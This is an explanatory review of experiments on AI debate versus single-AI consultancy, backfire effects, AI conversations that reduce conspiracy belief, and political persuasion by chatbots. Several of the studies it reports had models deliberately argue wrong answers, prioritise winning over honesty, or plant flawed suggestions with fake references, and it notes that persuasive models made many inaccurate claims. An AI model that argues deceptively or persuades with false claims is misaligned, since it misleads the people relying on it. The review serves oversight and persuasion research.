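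The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One was that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacterial and viral aerosols than surgical masks do. Someone with mainstream views might get this wrong because they believe that masks work in general. Judges marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence, then answered again after three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, in which they could ask questions. The experiment was a harsh test of one-sided argument because GPT-4o was told to put winning above honesty and had misinformation to support the false version of a claim, as well as reliable sources to support the truth.

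| Accuracy before → after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

After a debate, judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate than after a consultancy. The gap was 15 points for mainstream judges and 5 points for sceptics, and the sceptics' gap could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups could also be due to chance (p = 0.13), so the study doesn't establish that debate helps mainstream judges more than it helps sceptics.

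Nearly all of debate's advantage over consultancy for mainstream judges came from their abandoning fewer right answers. By the published figures, they corrected 43% of their wrong answers after a debate and 42% after a consultancy. But they abandoned 13% of their right answers after a debate, compared with 36% after a consultancy. Among all the judges, those who started out least confident were the easiest to mislead. They abandoned 40.7% of their right answers after a consultancy and 11.8% after a debate.

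Debate also improved the judges' confidence ratings. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always reported 50% would score 0.25. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, so this partly repeats the accuracy result. But mainstream judges who stayed wrong gained about twice as much confidence after a consultancy as after a debate.

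The comparison has a serious weakness because the debate judges were a select group who had already practised the task. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then invited 51 of them to judge debates, choosing people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. They started out only slightly more accurate, but someone can be good at evaluating arguments without knowing much about viruses. Some of the 10-point advantage probably comes from this selection and practice, but the study can't show how much.

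### When a lone AI argues against the judge

Rahman and colleagues assigned the consultant's position at random, so the consultant sometimes supported the judge's first answer and sometimes opposed it. The 223 sessions in which it opposed the judge are the closest thing in this research to pure AI critique. In those sessions, overall accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, while sceptics' accuracy rose from 59.8% to 65.4%.

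In 83 of these sessions, the judge started with a wrong answer, so the AI was right to object, and the judge corrected the answer in 62 (75%). In the other 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer but switched to the wrong one in 71 (51%). Judges recognised good objections more often than chance, but the AI objected to many more right answers than wrong ones, so switches to a wrong answer outnumbered corrections by nine.

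In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges adopted the AI's answer in 60% of the sessions in which it disagreed with them, and changed their answer in only 14% of the sessions in which it agreed. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance, but from these figures, giving way to the AI seems to have been the bigger problem.

Judges abandoned about half of their right answers when an AI argued against them, and their overall accuracy fell. The results don't establish that a lone critic makes people less accurate, though. A simple paired test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.5 for all judges and 0.1 for mainstream judges, and it treats several sessions with the same person as independent.

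It isn't clear why the sceptics did better. They corrected about as many errors as the mainstream judges (72% compared with 78%), but gave up far fewer right answers (39% compared with 61%). People who distrust official advice may also be slower to trust a confident chatbot with citations, but the study didn't test this.

### A larger experiment with one debate per person

Carro and colleagues published their experiment in October 2026. They analysed 507 human judgments on science and technology questions that most people know little about. One question was whether the US in the 1970s had banned supersonic passenger flights, which was the correct answer, or had given up research into them as not viable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Unlike Rahman and colleagues' judges, each person saw only one debate or took part in one consultancy, so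 nobody carried over practice from one to the other.

Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a significant gain even after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.028). With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. This doesn't yet show that debate is better than consultancy, because the difference between the two changes could still be due to chance even though only one was significant. Carro and colleagues report no direct test of that difference for human judges.

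The debate group's initial score was also 10 points lower than the consultancy group's. In the debate group, 51% of people had the correct general belief about their topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist at all, compared with 60% in the consultancy group. The debate group therefore had more errors to correct. Its initial score was below the 50% expected from guessing, so even a debate that left everyone guessing would have raised it.

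Two other groups provide a check, because they also read a debate and answered again before discussing the question, either with other people or with two AIs. The table gives their answers from before the discussion, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | Accuracy before → after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 41.3% → 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
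| Debate, later discussion with people | 52.0% → 63.0% | 21 of 61 | 7 of 66 |
| Debate, later discussion with AIs | 50.5% → 54.3% | 18 of 52 | 14 of 53 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% → 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

The headline gain of 16 points is the largest of three measurements of nearly the same effect. Across all 324 people who read a debate, accuracy rose by 10 points, from 48.5% to 58.6%. This smaller gain is less likely to be due to chance because it is based on more people.

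These counts allow a rough version of the missing test. The change in accuracy was 19 points better in the debate-only group than in the consultancy group (p ≈ 0.03), or 13 points better with all three debate groups included (p ≈ 0.1). This is only suggestive evidence that debate leads to better overall accuracy than consultancy, but there is much stronger evidence that it leads people to keep more of their right answers. People who read a debate abandoned 16% of their right answers, compared with 44% in the consultancy group (p < 0.001). Choosing this comparison after seeing the data would normally be a reason for doubt, but Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern.

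The comparison still calls for some caution because people in the debate groups read a finished transcript, while people in the consultancy group exchanged messages with the AI. A conversation may be more persuasive than a transcript. Average hourly pay also ranged from £10.40 to £19.63 across conditions, which suggests that the researchers recruited the groups separately, so the groups may have differed in ways nobody measured.

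Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. In the debate-only group, where accuracy did improve, it rose from 58 to 68. People who had read a debate were right more often when they were highly confident. In a pooled sample, 75% of their answers given with a confidence of at least 85 were right, compared with 61% of all their answers.

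#### Related questions and voting

Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, which may be true, but their experiment doesn't support it. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different one on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% on the original questions before the debate and 58.4% on the new ones afterwards. The p-value for doing better than chance on the new questions was 1.0 after correction for multiple tests, and would be about 0.14 without it. The researchers note that people did almost exactly as well on the new questions as others did on the question they had read about. But the confidence interval for that difference runs from 13 points worse on the new questions to 15 points better, which is consistent with no transfer at all.

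The highest accuracy for human judges, 65.3%, came from hypothetical weighted votes. After the experiment, the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated what each group would have decided if more confident members' votes had counted for more. A simple majority vote would have been right 62.5% of the time, or in just two fewer groups.

Most of the benefit of voting is arithmetic. If three people judge independently and each has a probability p of being right, then:

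Chance that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When p is 58.6%, the accuracy of everyone who read a debate, the formula gives 63%. By the same formula, groups are less accurate than individuals when p is below 50%, so voting is useful only after something else has made people better than chance. Groups were no more accurate after discussing the question (62.2%, compared with 63.0% before), although they became more confident.

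AI judges gained less from debates than people did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but most other models showed no significant gain, and the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably learned less from the debates because they already knew many of the facts.

### Whether hearing the other side protects people

The two main experiments used different questions, AI models and kinds of judges, but both found that debate protected right answers without correcting more wrong ones.

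| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues: consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Rahman and colleagues: consultancy, AI opposed the judge | 75% | 51% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate, all three groups | 35% | 16% |
| Carro and colleagues: consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Hearing both sides seems to protect people from much of the harm that one-sided argument can do. When a lone AI argues against a judge's correct answer, she has to defend it herself, whereas in a debate one of the AIs defends it for her. But in a debate an AI also defends her answer when it is wrong, which is probably why judges in Rahman and colleagues' study corrected 75% of their errors when a lone AI opposed them but only 45% after a debate.

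Whether a lone critic or a debate helps more therefore depends on how often people are right to begin with. If the rates from Rahman and colleagues' study stayed the same, a lone critic would raise accuracy only for people who start below about 60%, and a debate only for those who start below about 75%. The lone critic would help more than the debate for people who start below about 46%. These thresholds are rough, since the rates would probably change with the difficulty of the questions, and the debate judges were a select group.

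Consultancy also exaggerates the danger of ordinary AI advice, because a consultant is wrong half the time by design. One-sided argument can be useful when the AI argues for the truth, as in conversations that have reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Recchia and colleagues tested a more realistic case, using a chatbot whose own answers were right 75% of the time. They gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone guessed first, then questioned the chatbot. A randomly chosen half of the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation.

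Reading both sides made people less willing to follow the chatbot. On average, the odds they gave its answer rose about threefold, compared with fivefold for people who didn't read both. They were more accurate on the questions that the chatbot got wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. Overall, they were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but they didn't improve significantly more from their first guesses. Neither group beat the chatbot's 75%. As in the news-sorting experiment, extra doubt can also make people miss right answers when the AI is usually right.

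The protection also depends on the judge responding to the substance of the arguments. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a study of 369 people, found that presentation features unrelated to the truth can sway human judges of AI debates.

None of these judges were evaluating their own plans, so the results can't show how a bakery owner would react to a debate about her plan to open a second shop. They do suggest that she should ask for the best reply to a chatbot's objection before letting it change her mind.

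## Persuasion experiments and the evidence for backfire

People who heard a single AI argue for one answer often accepted it too readily. Persuasion researchers have long worried about the opposite problem, backfire, in which evidence against a belief strengthens it. If backfire were common, AI critique could do harm even when its objections were correct, and it would do the most harm to the people who most needed correcting.

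### Where the idea came from

In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper asked 48 students to read about two studies of the death penalty. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. One study suggested that it deters murder, and the other suggested that it doesn't. Students on both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and afterwards said their original views had grown stronger.

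This experiment can't show that arguments backfire, though people often cite it as evidence that they do. Every student read evidence for both sides, so there was no comparison group that hadn't read the opposing study. The researchers also asked students how much their views had changed, instead of comparing ratings from before and after. Someone who has just spent time finding fault with a study may feel more certain even if their view hasn't changed.

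*Nudges in a post-truth world* describes a 2010 experiment by Nyhan and Reifler that did include a comparison group. Participants read a mock news article with a real quotation from President Bush implying that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction when the US invaded in 2003. Some versions added a correction, based on an official report that had found no such weapons. Conservatives who read the correction agreed more strongly that Iraq had the weapons than those who didn't.

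This was backfire in the strict sense, but the result was fragile. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment a year later, the correction made conservatives' beliefs more accurate, according to *Processing political misinformation*. Backfire appeared only among conservatives who considered Iraq the most important problem facing the country. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that backfire requires a strong belief currently tied to a person's political identity. That is plausible, but researchers who examine enough subgroups will usually find one that moved the wrong way by chance.

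Later studies had the same weakness. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer reviewed the research in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (2020) and found that reports of people defending their worldview against a correction came almost entirely from subgroups. The subgroup also differed from study to study. It was Republicans with a strong interest in politics in one, politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin in another, and people very worried about vaccine side effects in a third.

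### Larger tests

*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) reports five experiments, with more than 10,000 people, that tested corrections on 52 issues chosen because their ideological importance made backfire likely. None of the corrections backfired. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) reports three more survey experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample, that also found no backfire, even under conditions that should in theory have favoured it.

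*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) investigated why earlier studies might have reported backfire that hadn't occurred. In two experiments, 920 people rated how strongly they believed 21 false claims. These ranged from important claims, such as one about the causes of the gender pay gap, to trivial ones, such as the claim that Marmite, a British spread, is mostly meat. One group read a short correction after each claim, while the control group only gave ratings. Three weeks later, everyone rated the claims again.

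Belief fell much further in the correction group, and no claim backfired more often there than in the control group. The claims that seemed to backfire most had the least reliable ratings, meaning that people in the control group rated them inconsistently three weeks apart. The correlation between reliability and the backfire rate was −0.61 in one experiment and −0.73 in the other. Backfire had no detectable relationship with how important people considered a claim or how strongly they had believed it, although the identity explanation predicts one.

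These tests suggest that backfire is rare, but they don't rule it out, because beliefs can become more accurate on average while a few people become more convinced of the misinformation. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* found a possible case in an experiment that gave participants reasons to distrust the source of a correction. They relied more on the misinformation in their written answers than people who had seen no correction, though rating scales showed no backfire. One participant reasoned that if the government said a sports arena hadn't caused its deficit, the arena probably had. This isn't necessarily irrational. If you think a source is more likely to deny a claim when it is true, a denial is evidence for the claim.

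### Resistance without backfire

Suppose a man is 80% sure that the moon landings were faked, and would stay at 80% if he heard no argument. If he weighed a good argument calmly, his confidence would drop to 65%.

If a man is 80% confident in a belief and reads an argument against it, the argument has backfired only if he ends up above 80%. If he stays at 80%, he has not responded. He may have skimmed the argument, known it already or judged it weak. If he drops only to 75% because he resents the suggestion that he is gullible, he is being defensive, but the argument has still helped. He could also be defensive by refusing to budge because someone is obviously trying to change his mind. Psychologists call this kind of resistance to pressure reactance, and it could keep him at 80% without pushing him higher.

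These reactions call for different remedies. A gentler tone might help when someone is defensive, but someone who didn't respond because the argument was weak needs a better argument. If backfire were common, it would sometimes be best not to argue at all.

#### Why counting people who move the wrong way is misleading

Researchers sometimes measure backfire by counting everyone whose rating moved away from the truth. But people rarely give exactly the same rating twice. If a correction lowers everyone's belief in a false claim by the same amount, some people will still give a higher rating the second time, just by chance. When the random changes follow a bell curve:

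Share who appear to backfire = Φ(−d / [s√(2(1 − r))])

Here d is the real fall in belief, s is the standard deviation of the ratings, and r is the correlation between two ratings of the same claim when no correction is given. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

In their 2020 review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues illustrated this with simulated ratings from one measure with r = 0.85 and another with r = 0.40. On both measures, they lowered everyone's second rating by 2.5 points to represent a correction that worked equally well for everyone. If s is 3, the formula gives an apparent backfire rate of 6% for the reliable measure and 22% for the unreliable one.

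Researchers are especially likely to misinterpret changes in belief among people who start with an extreme rating. Someone who rates a claim 1 out of 10 may be in an unusually doubtful mood, and will probably rate it higher next time whatever they read in between. Because of this effect, called regression to the mean, a researcher who studies only people with low initial belief can see their ratings rise and wrongly blame the correction.

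The review also found more reports of backfire where measurement was weaker. Backfire appeared in 37% of results based on a single question, compared with 8% of those that combined several questions. A control group that rates the claim twice without reading a correction shows how much of the change in ratings is noise.

### A reported backfire rate of 39%

In *When Truth Misleads*, Müller and Holzinger (2026) reported a backfire rate of 39.3% for traditional fact-checks and 13.6% for an alternative they call phase-aware coherence analysis. The alternative shows how a claim looks to communities that trust different sources, instead of giving a verdict from an authority. The participants, 45 students in Austria, rated three claims twice. Between the ratings, one group read fact-checks, another read the alternative, and a third read neither.

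| | Fact-check | Alternative | No intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings that moved away from the truth | 22 of 56 (39.3%) | 6 of 44 (13.6%) | 15 of 58 (25.9%) |
| Average move towards the truth (0–10 scale) | −0.39 | 0.00 | −0.14 |

A quarter of the ratings in the control group moved away from the truth, even though those students had nothing to react against. The share was 13 percentage points higher with the fact-checks. A simple test gives p ≈ 0.13 for this difference, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests because the test treats several ratings from one student as independent. The average changes in the three groups did not differ significantly either (p = 0.44). The difference between the fact-check and the alternative is harder to attribute to chance, but a comparison between two treatments can't show that either one backfired.

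The sample sizes are also puzzling. Müller and Holzinger list 54 before-and-after ratings of the first claim, from only 45 students. The paper may have counted some students twice or given the wrong number of participants.

After the fact-checks, students believed all three claims less. Belief fell by 1.0 point for the false claim, about the health effects of 5G, and by 0.7 and 1.4 points for the two true claims, about city trees reducing air pollution and about mRNA vaccines and DNA. Backfire, in which people defend their views against correction, would not explain why belief in the false claim also fell. The students may instead have become suspicious of any statement that someone had checked.

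The vaccine result is worth testing again, because belief in that claim fell by only 0.2 points in the control group. But only 19 students rated it after a fact-check. The paper's model also predicts that fact-checks from mainstream institutions will backfire mostly among people who distrust those institutions. In the data, distrustful students' average rating did not change after a fact-check, while students who trusted institutions moved furthest from the truth. The experiment included only five distrustful students, so it provides almost no evidence about the people the theory mainly concerns.

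### Conversations about conspiracy theories

In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people who believed conspiracy theories discuss them with an AI that argued against the theories. Belief fell substantially, and the effect was still present two months later. Conspiracy theories are a hard test for critique because many researchers have assumed that believers are protecting an identity or worldview and that evidence won't change their minds.

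The 2024 study did not establish why the AI was persuasive. The AI was polite and patient, wrote long replies and was introduced as neutral, so people might have been responding to any of these rather than to its evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these possibilities by changing one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 US adults.

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. An AI model summarised the theory in one statement, and the participant rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people who gave at least 50. They then talked with an AI that had read their reasons, and rated the same statement again. The first experiment, with 1,290 people, used GPT-4 and compared these versions:

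| Version | What was different | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The AI argued against the theory with reasons and evidence | 10.9 points |
| Just the facts | It had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | It wrote about half as much | 13.8 |
| Debate | Participants read that they would be debating the AI | 11.9 |
| Open persuasion | Participants read that the AI would try to change their mind | 9.1 |
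| No facts | It had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was significantly less effective than the baseline. Two other versions changed how the researchers measured belief, which made no significant difference. One left the participant's own evidence out of the statement, in case people were only conceding that this evidence was wrong.

The second experiment, with 903 people, used GPT-5.2 and added a control group who talked with the AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 1.4 points in the control group, 11.8 points among people who received a single message tailored to their theory, and 14.6 points among people who had the full conversation. Most of the effect therefore came from the first reply and didn't require the AI to build a relationship or wear anyone down.

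#### What happened when the AI had no facts

The version without evidence still told people that their theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and feelings. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked the participant to consider the people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. Another AI model, which coded the conversations, rated it as friendly as the baseline version. But the version without evidence made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

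The baseline AI often gave concrete facts. For example, someone who thought the moon landings were fake because the flag seemed to wave could learn that the flag had a horizontal rod along the top. Across the conversations, belief fell further when the AI's first message contained more evidence or cited more sources. Friendliness, stories and appeals to empathy were not associated with larger drops. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the randomized ones, because the AI may have had better evidence against the theories that were easier to give up.

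Telling the AI to avoid facts also removed reasoning, sources and precision. The experiment shows that some part of this combination was necessary, but not which part. The AI was no less persuasive when it wrote less and made about a third fewer claims, so a few relevant facts may persuade people as well as a long list.

#### Why defensiveness doesn't seem to be the main obstacle

In the experiment, belief fell by similar amounts in the ordinary conversation and in the debate, where people were told that the AI wanted to change their minds. The warm conversation without awkward facts reduced belief least. If people mainly rejected criticism because they felt attacked, the debate should have provoked reactance and worked less well than the ordinary conversation. The warm conversation should have worked best, since it gave people the least to defend themselves against.

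The version of the AI that only informed people was just as effective as the baseline, although its messages were much less friendly, scoring more than a standard deviation lower on rapport. Trust in AI increased the effect but wasn't necessary for it. In a pooled analysis that included the 2024 experiments, people whose trust in AI was well below average still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than a control group.

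Defensiveness may still have weakened the effect. The altered versions in the table had only about 130 people each, so Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only a loss of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the baseline effect. Open persuasion might therefore have reduced the effect by several points without their detecting it. The debate version also changed only what participants read about the exchange, not the AI's instructions, so it doesn't show how people would react to an AI that mocked them.

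The averages also include many people whose belief did not fall. In the versions with facts, about 45% of the participants who explained their reaction had not lowered their rating. They complained of shallow arguments, insufficient evidence and bias. After the full conversation in the second experiment, belief still averaged 66 out of 100, and 23% of those who had started above the midpoint ended below it. Most believers became less sure of their theory or did not change, and relatively few rejected it.

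People whose beliefs did not change may have called the evidence weak to defend themselves, or they may have been right that it was weak. Beliefs changed less among people who had heard earlier arguments against their theory and found them unconvincing, which fits either explanation. Yet the effect was about as large for people who were nearly certain of their theory as for people who were closer to undecided. It was somewhat smaller for people who considered the theory very important to their worldview (9.8 points compared with 14.7), but that difference could be due to chance.

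Most people also have less to lose by giving up a theory about the moon landings than by giving up a plan of their own. The conspiracy experiments show that evidence can change strongly held beliefs, but not that people respond as readily to criticism of their own work.

### Chatbots that argue against people's politics

One study, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), does report widespread backfire against chatbots. In it, 336 US adults discussed defence spending with a chatbot that argued for lower spending, one that argued for higher spending, or a neutral one. The researchers instructed both persuasive chatbots to appeal to fiscal conservatism without naming it. Before and after the discussion, participants rated on an eight-point scale how much they wanted to cut or increase spending.

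On average, the chatbots did not backfire. Support for spending rose by 0.18 points with the chatbot that argued for more spending, fell by 0.25 with the neutral chatbot, and fell by 0.44 with the chatbot that argued for less. The difference from the neutral chatbot was statistically significant for the chatbot that argued for more spending, but not for the one that argued for less.

The claim about backfire concerns people whose politics clashed with the chatbot's position. Wise and colleagues report that 12 of 35 conservatives backfired when the chatbot argued for cuts, and 32 of 62 liberals backfired when it argued for increases. The neutral chatbot again shows how many people would have moved anyway:

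| Moved away from the opposing chatbot's position | With the opposing chatbot | With the neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives who raised their preferred spending | 12 of 35 (34%) | 9 of 35 (26%) |
| Liberals who lowered their preferred spending | 7 of 62 (11%) | 9 of 68 (13%) |

Among conservatives, the excess is three people, which could easily be due to chance. The count of 12 is also uncertain, because the paper counts them all as raising their preference but describes eight of them as selecting a lower one. Liberals were slightly less likely to move away from the opposing chatbot than from the neutral one. The 32 liberals whom the paper counts as backfiring did not change their ratings. Of the 62 liberals, 23 (37%) moved towards the opposing chatbot's position, compared with 13% with the neutral chatbot.

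Wise and colleagues counted the 32 based on what they said. Many argued fiercely with the chatbot or scolded it, and some gave firmer reasons for their view afterwards. One wrote that the discussion had "crystalized my thinking". But people can say this after any conversation that makes them put their view into words. For example, a liberal who talked with the chatbot that agreed with her wrote that she felt "even more strongly" about cutting military spending.

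Self-reported hardening could still reflect a change the ratings missed. Many liberals started at or near the bottom of the scale, so they had little room to show greater opposition to spending. People can also become more certain of an opinion without wanting a larger cut. To test this, researchers would need to ask everyone how certain they were before and after, and compare the change with that of people who talked with the neutral chatbot. The students in the 1979 experiment also reported that their views had hardened, but that experiment had no such comparison.

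Becoming more committed to a view can be reasonable when a capable AI produces only weak arguments against it.

The study is also small, and it lost 178 of the 514 people recruited because they did not finish, had connection problems or did not exchange enough messages with the chatbot. The people who most disliked arguing with a machine may have been among them, and nobody knows whether or how their views changed.

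### What makes political AI persuasive

Much larger experiments have measured how far AI can move political opinions in general. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. The AI argued for an assigned position, and the researchers compared participants' opinions afterwards with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They tested 19 language models, several ways of training them to persuade and eight sets of instructions.

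On average, the conversations moved people 9.4 points on a 100-point scale towards the AI's position. People who initially disagreed with it moved 15.2 points. They had more room to move, but as a group they clearly did not become more opposed. A month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained.

The most effective instruction told the AI to provide many facts and much evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the AI to be as persuasive as it could. Two instructions based on psychological theories did worse than this simple instruction. One told the AI to reframe the issue in terms of the person's own moral values, and the other told it to use deep canvassing, a technique in which campaigners listen to people and exchange personal experiences. Tailoring arguments to the person's attitudes and background added less than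 half a point on average.

Costello and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues also found this pattern when they tested AI canvassers during the 2025 Canadian national election and the Polish presidential election. The canvassers were much less persuasive when factual claims were removed. Supplying information seems to matter more than avoiding offence, both for conspiracy theories and for ordinary politics.

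It's less clear how AI compares with other ways of persuading people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) tested 5,267 people and found no evidence that a chatbot was more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), based on 18,978 conversations, reports that newer systems were more persuasive than skilled human persuaders, including elite debaters, who had strong incentives to win. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI also led people to act, for example by signing a real petition with their name and email address.

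#### More persuasive and less accurate

The claims that made the AI persuasive were not always accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate overall, but the share was lower in several of the most persuasive settings.

When instructed to focus on information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share that was accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In one of the experiments, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56%. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions is estimated to produce a shift of 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate.

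False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded no more people than it did with the ordinary information prompt. Across all the settings, the number of inaccurate claims had no detectable link with persuasion once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. The models may have run out of reliable facts and kept making claims.

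Readers may have little protection against false claims, though, because such claims did not clearly make the AI less persuasive. In the experiment, a message with many facts changed people's minds even when a substantial share of those facts was wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot for every possible objection to a plan may get the same mixture of true and false claims.

### When a change of mind is an improvement

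A persuasion experiment can show that people moved towards the AI's position without showing that they moved towards the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the AI positions from both left and right, on issues with no agreed answer, so their 9.4-point effect measures influence, not accuracy. Even in the conspiracy experiments, a fall in belief is an improvement only if the theory is false. Most popular conspiracy theories are false, but some conspiracies are real, and the 2026 experiments measured how much people's belief fell, not whether they became better at telling true theories from false ones.

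How often the AI needs to be right depends on how close people already are to the truth. Suppose an AI moves everyone's confidence by an amount d towards whatever it argues for, and argues for the truth a share q of the time. If a person's confidence starts at a distance g from the truth, the average change in squared error, the quantity behind the Brier score, is:

Change in error = d² − 2dg(2q − 1)

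Persuasion by an AI reduces a person's average squared error only if q is greater than ½ + d/(4g), where q is how often the AI argues for the truth, d is how far it moves the person's belief, and g is how far that belief was from the truth. If an AI moves people by 10 percentage points, someone who is 50% sure of a true claim is 50 points from the truth, so the AI helps on average if it argues for the truth more than 55% of the time. Someone who is already 90% sure is only 10 points away, so the AI has to argue for the truth more than 75% of the time. An AI that does so exactly half the time increases the average squared error of both people.

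The calculation assumes that true and false arguments are equally persuasive, which is sometimes too optimistic. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who got no feedback were more often persuaded by a chatbot that was always wrong than by one that was always right. True arguments may be more persuasive than false ones when people can check the evidence, or when a second AI points out the errors.

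Persuasion studies can therefore disagree less than they appear to. An AI that moves conspiracy believers by 12 points with good evidence is as persuasive as one that moves voters by 12 points when 30% of its claims are false. Researchers who record only the 12 points can't distinguish the two cases, and neither can a participant who leaves the conversation feeling better informed.

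## Experiments in which the AI's advice is wrong

To tell whether people judge an AI's advice or just comply with it, researchers plant errors in AI output, or instruct an AI to argue for wrong answers, and count how often people follow the bad advice. They use bad advice because only people who check it have a chance of rejecting it, whereas with good advice, people who check and people who don't usually reach the same answer.

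Following wrong advice isn't always a sign of poor judgment. A driver whose navigation app has been right for years has good reason to follow it without checking the route, even if it once leads her to a closed road. Someone outsources their judgment when they adopt an AI's verdict without evaluating its argument and without good reason to think the AI is reliable on that kind of question. Seeing a person follow one wrong answer isn't enough to tell whether they did this. Experiments are more informative when they measure whether people accept bad suggestions less often than good ones, and whether they stop following an AI that keeps getting things wrong.

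### Sound and flawed suggestions on students' own work

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, ran the closest test of bad critique, in a data science course at a US university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal that took a side in a debate about teaching and explained what data would test their position. GPT-4.1 then wrote eight suggestions for improving each draft. Four were sound, and the researchers had instructed the model to build a different flaw into each of the others:

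- an invented or misapplied theory, with fake references
- a source of data that was irrelevant to the proposal
- an illogical interpretation of the possible results
- advice to put the main hypothesis after a long background section, which doesn't suit a short proposal

The researchers checked 152 of the suggestions and found that 147 were sound or flawed as intended. All students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes. One group could accept all the suggestions, reject them all or choose some. Another had to accept or reject each one separately, and a third also had to write a reason for each decision.

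| | Bulk choice | One by one | One by one, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 62 | 65 | 64 |
| Accepted all eight suggestions | 32% | 31% | 16% |
| Acceptance of sound suggestions | unknown | 81% | 86% |
| Acceptance of flawed suggestions | unknown | 65% | 41% |

Some figures are unknown because an interface error stopped students in the bulk group from selecting more than one suggestion if they chose "some".

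Requiring eight clicks instead of one barely changed how many students accepted every suggestion, but writing reasons helped. Students who wrote reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions and at least as many sound ones, so the gap between the two acceptance rates grew from 16 percentage points to 45. Counting both accepting a sound suggestion and rejecting a flawed one as right, students made the right decision 58% of the time without giving reasons and about 72% of the time with them. The news-sorting devil's advocate and cognitive forcing did less well, because both made people reject good advice as well as bad.

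It isn't clear why writing reasons worked. It takes longer, and being asked for a reason may make students suspect that some of the suggestions are bad. Tao and colleagues doubt that suspicion explains the result, because students did not reject more of the sound suggestions. But a suspicious student might read everything more carefully and still accept the sound suggestions. Careful reading was certainly rare. Among students who decided one by one without giving reasons, those who accepted everything typically spent 53 seconds on all eight decisions, compared with two minutes for the rest.

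Many of the written reasons were thin, such as "stronger evidence" or "it's reasonable". Only 14 of the students who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it might be false. Another 18 rejected it only because it contradicted their argument or seemed irrelevant to it. One asked, "why would I propose evidence that goes against that?" These students were right to reject the theory, and their decision counts as good judgment in the experiment, but the same defensive reasoning would also lead them to reject a sound counterargument.

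Students who recognised the invented theory often did so because they knew something about theories of learning. Asking for reasons may therefore mostly help people who are already well informed, but the researchers could not test this because the activity was anonymous. They also did not measure whether revising the proposals improved them. Half of the AI's suggestions were flawed, which is much worse than a current model would normally do, so the 65% and 41% are useful for comparing the groups but not for predicting how often students accept bad advice in ordinary use.

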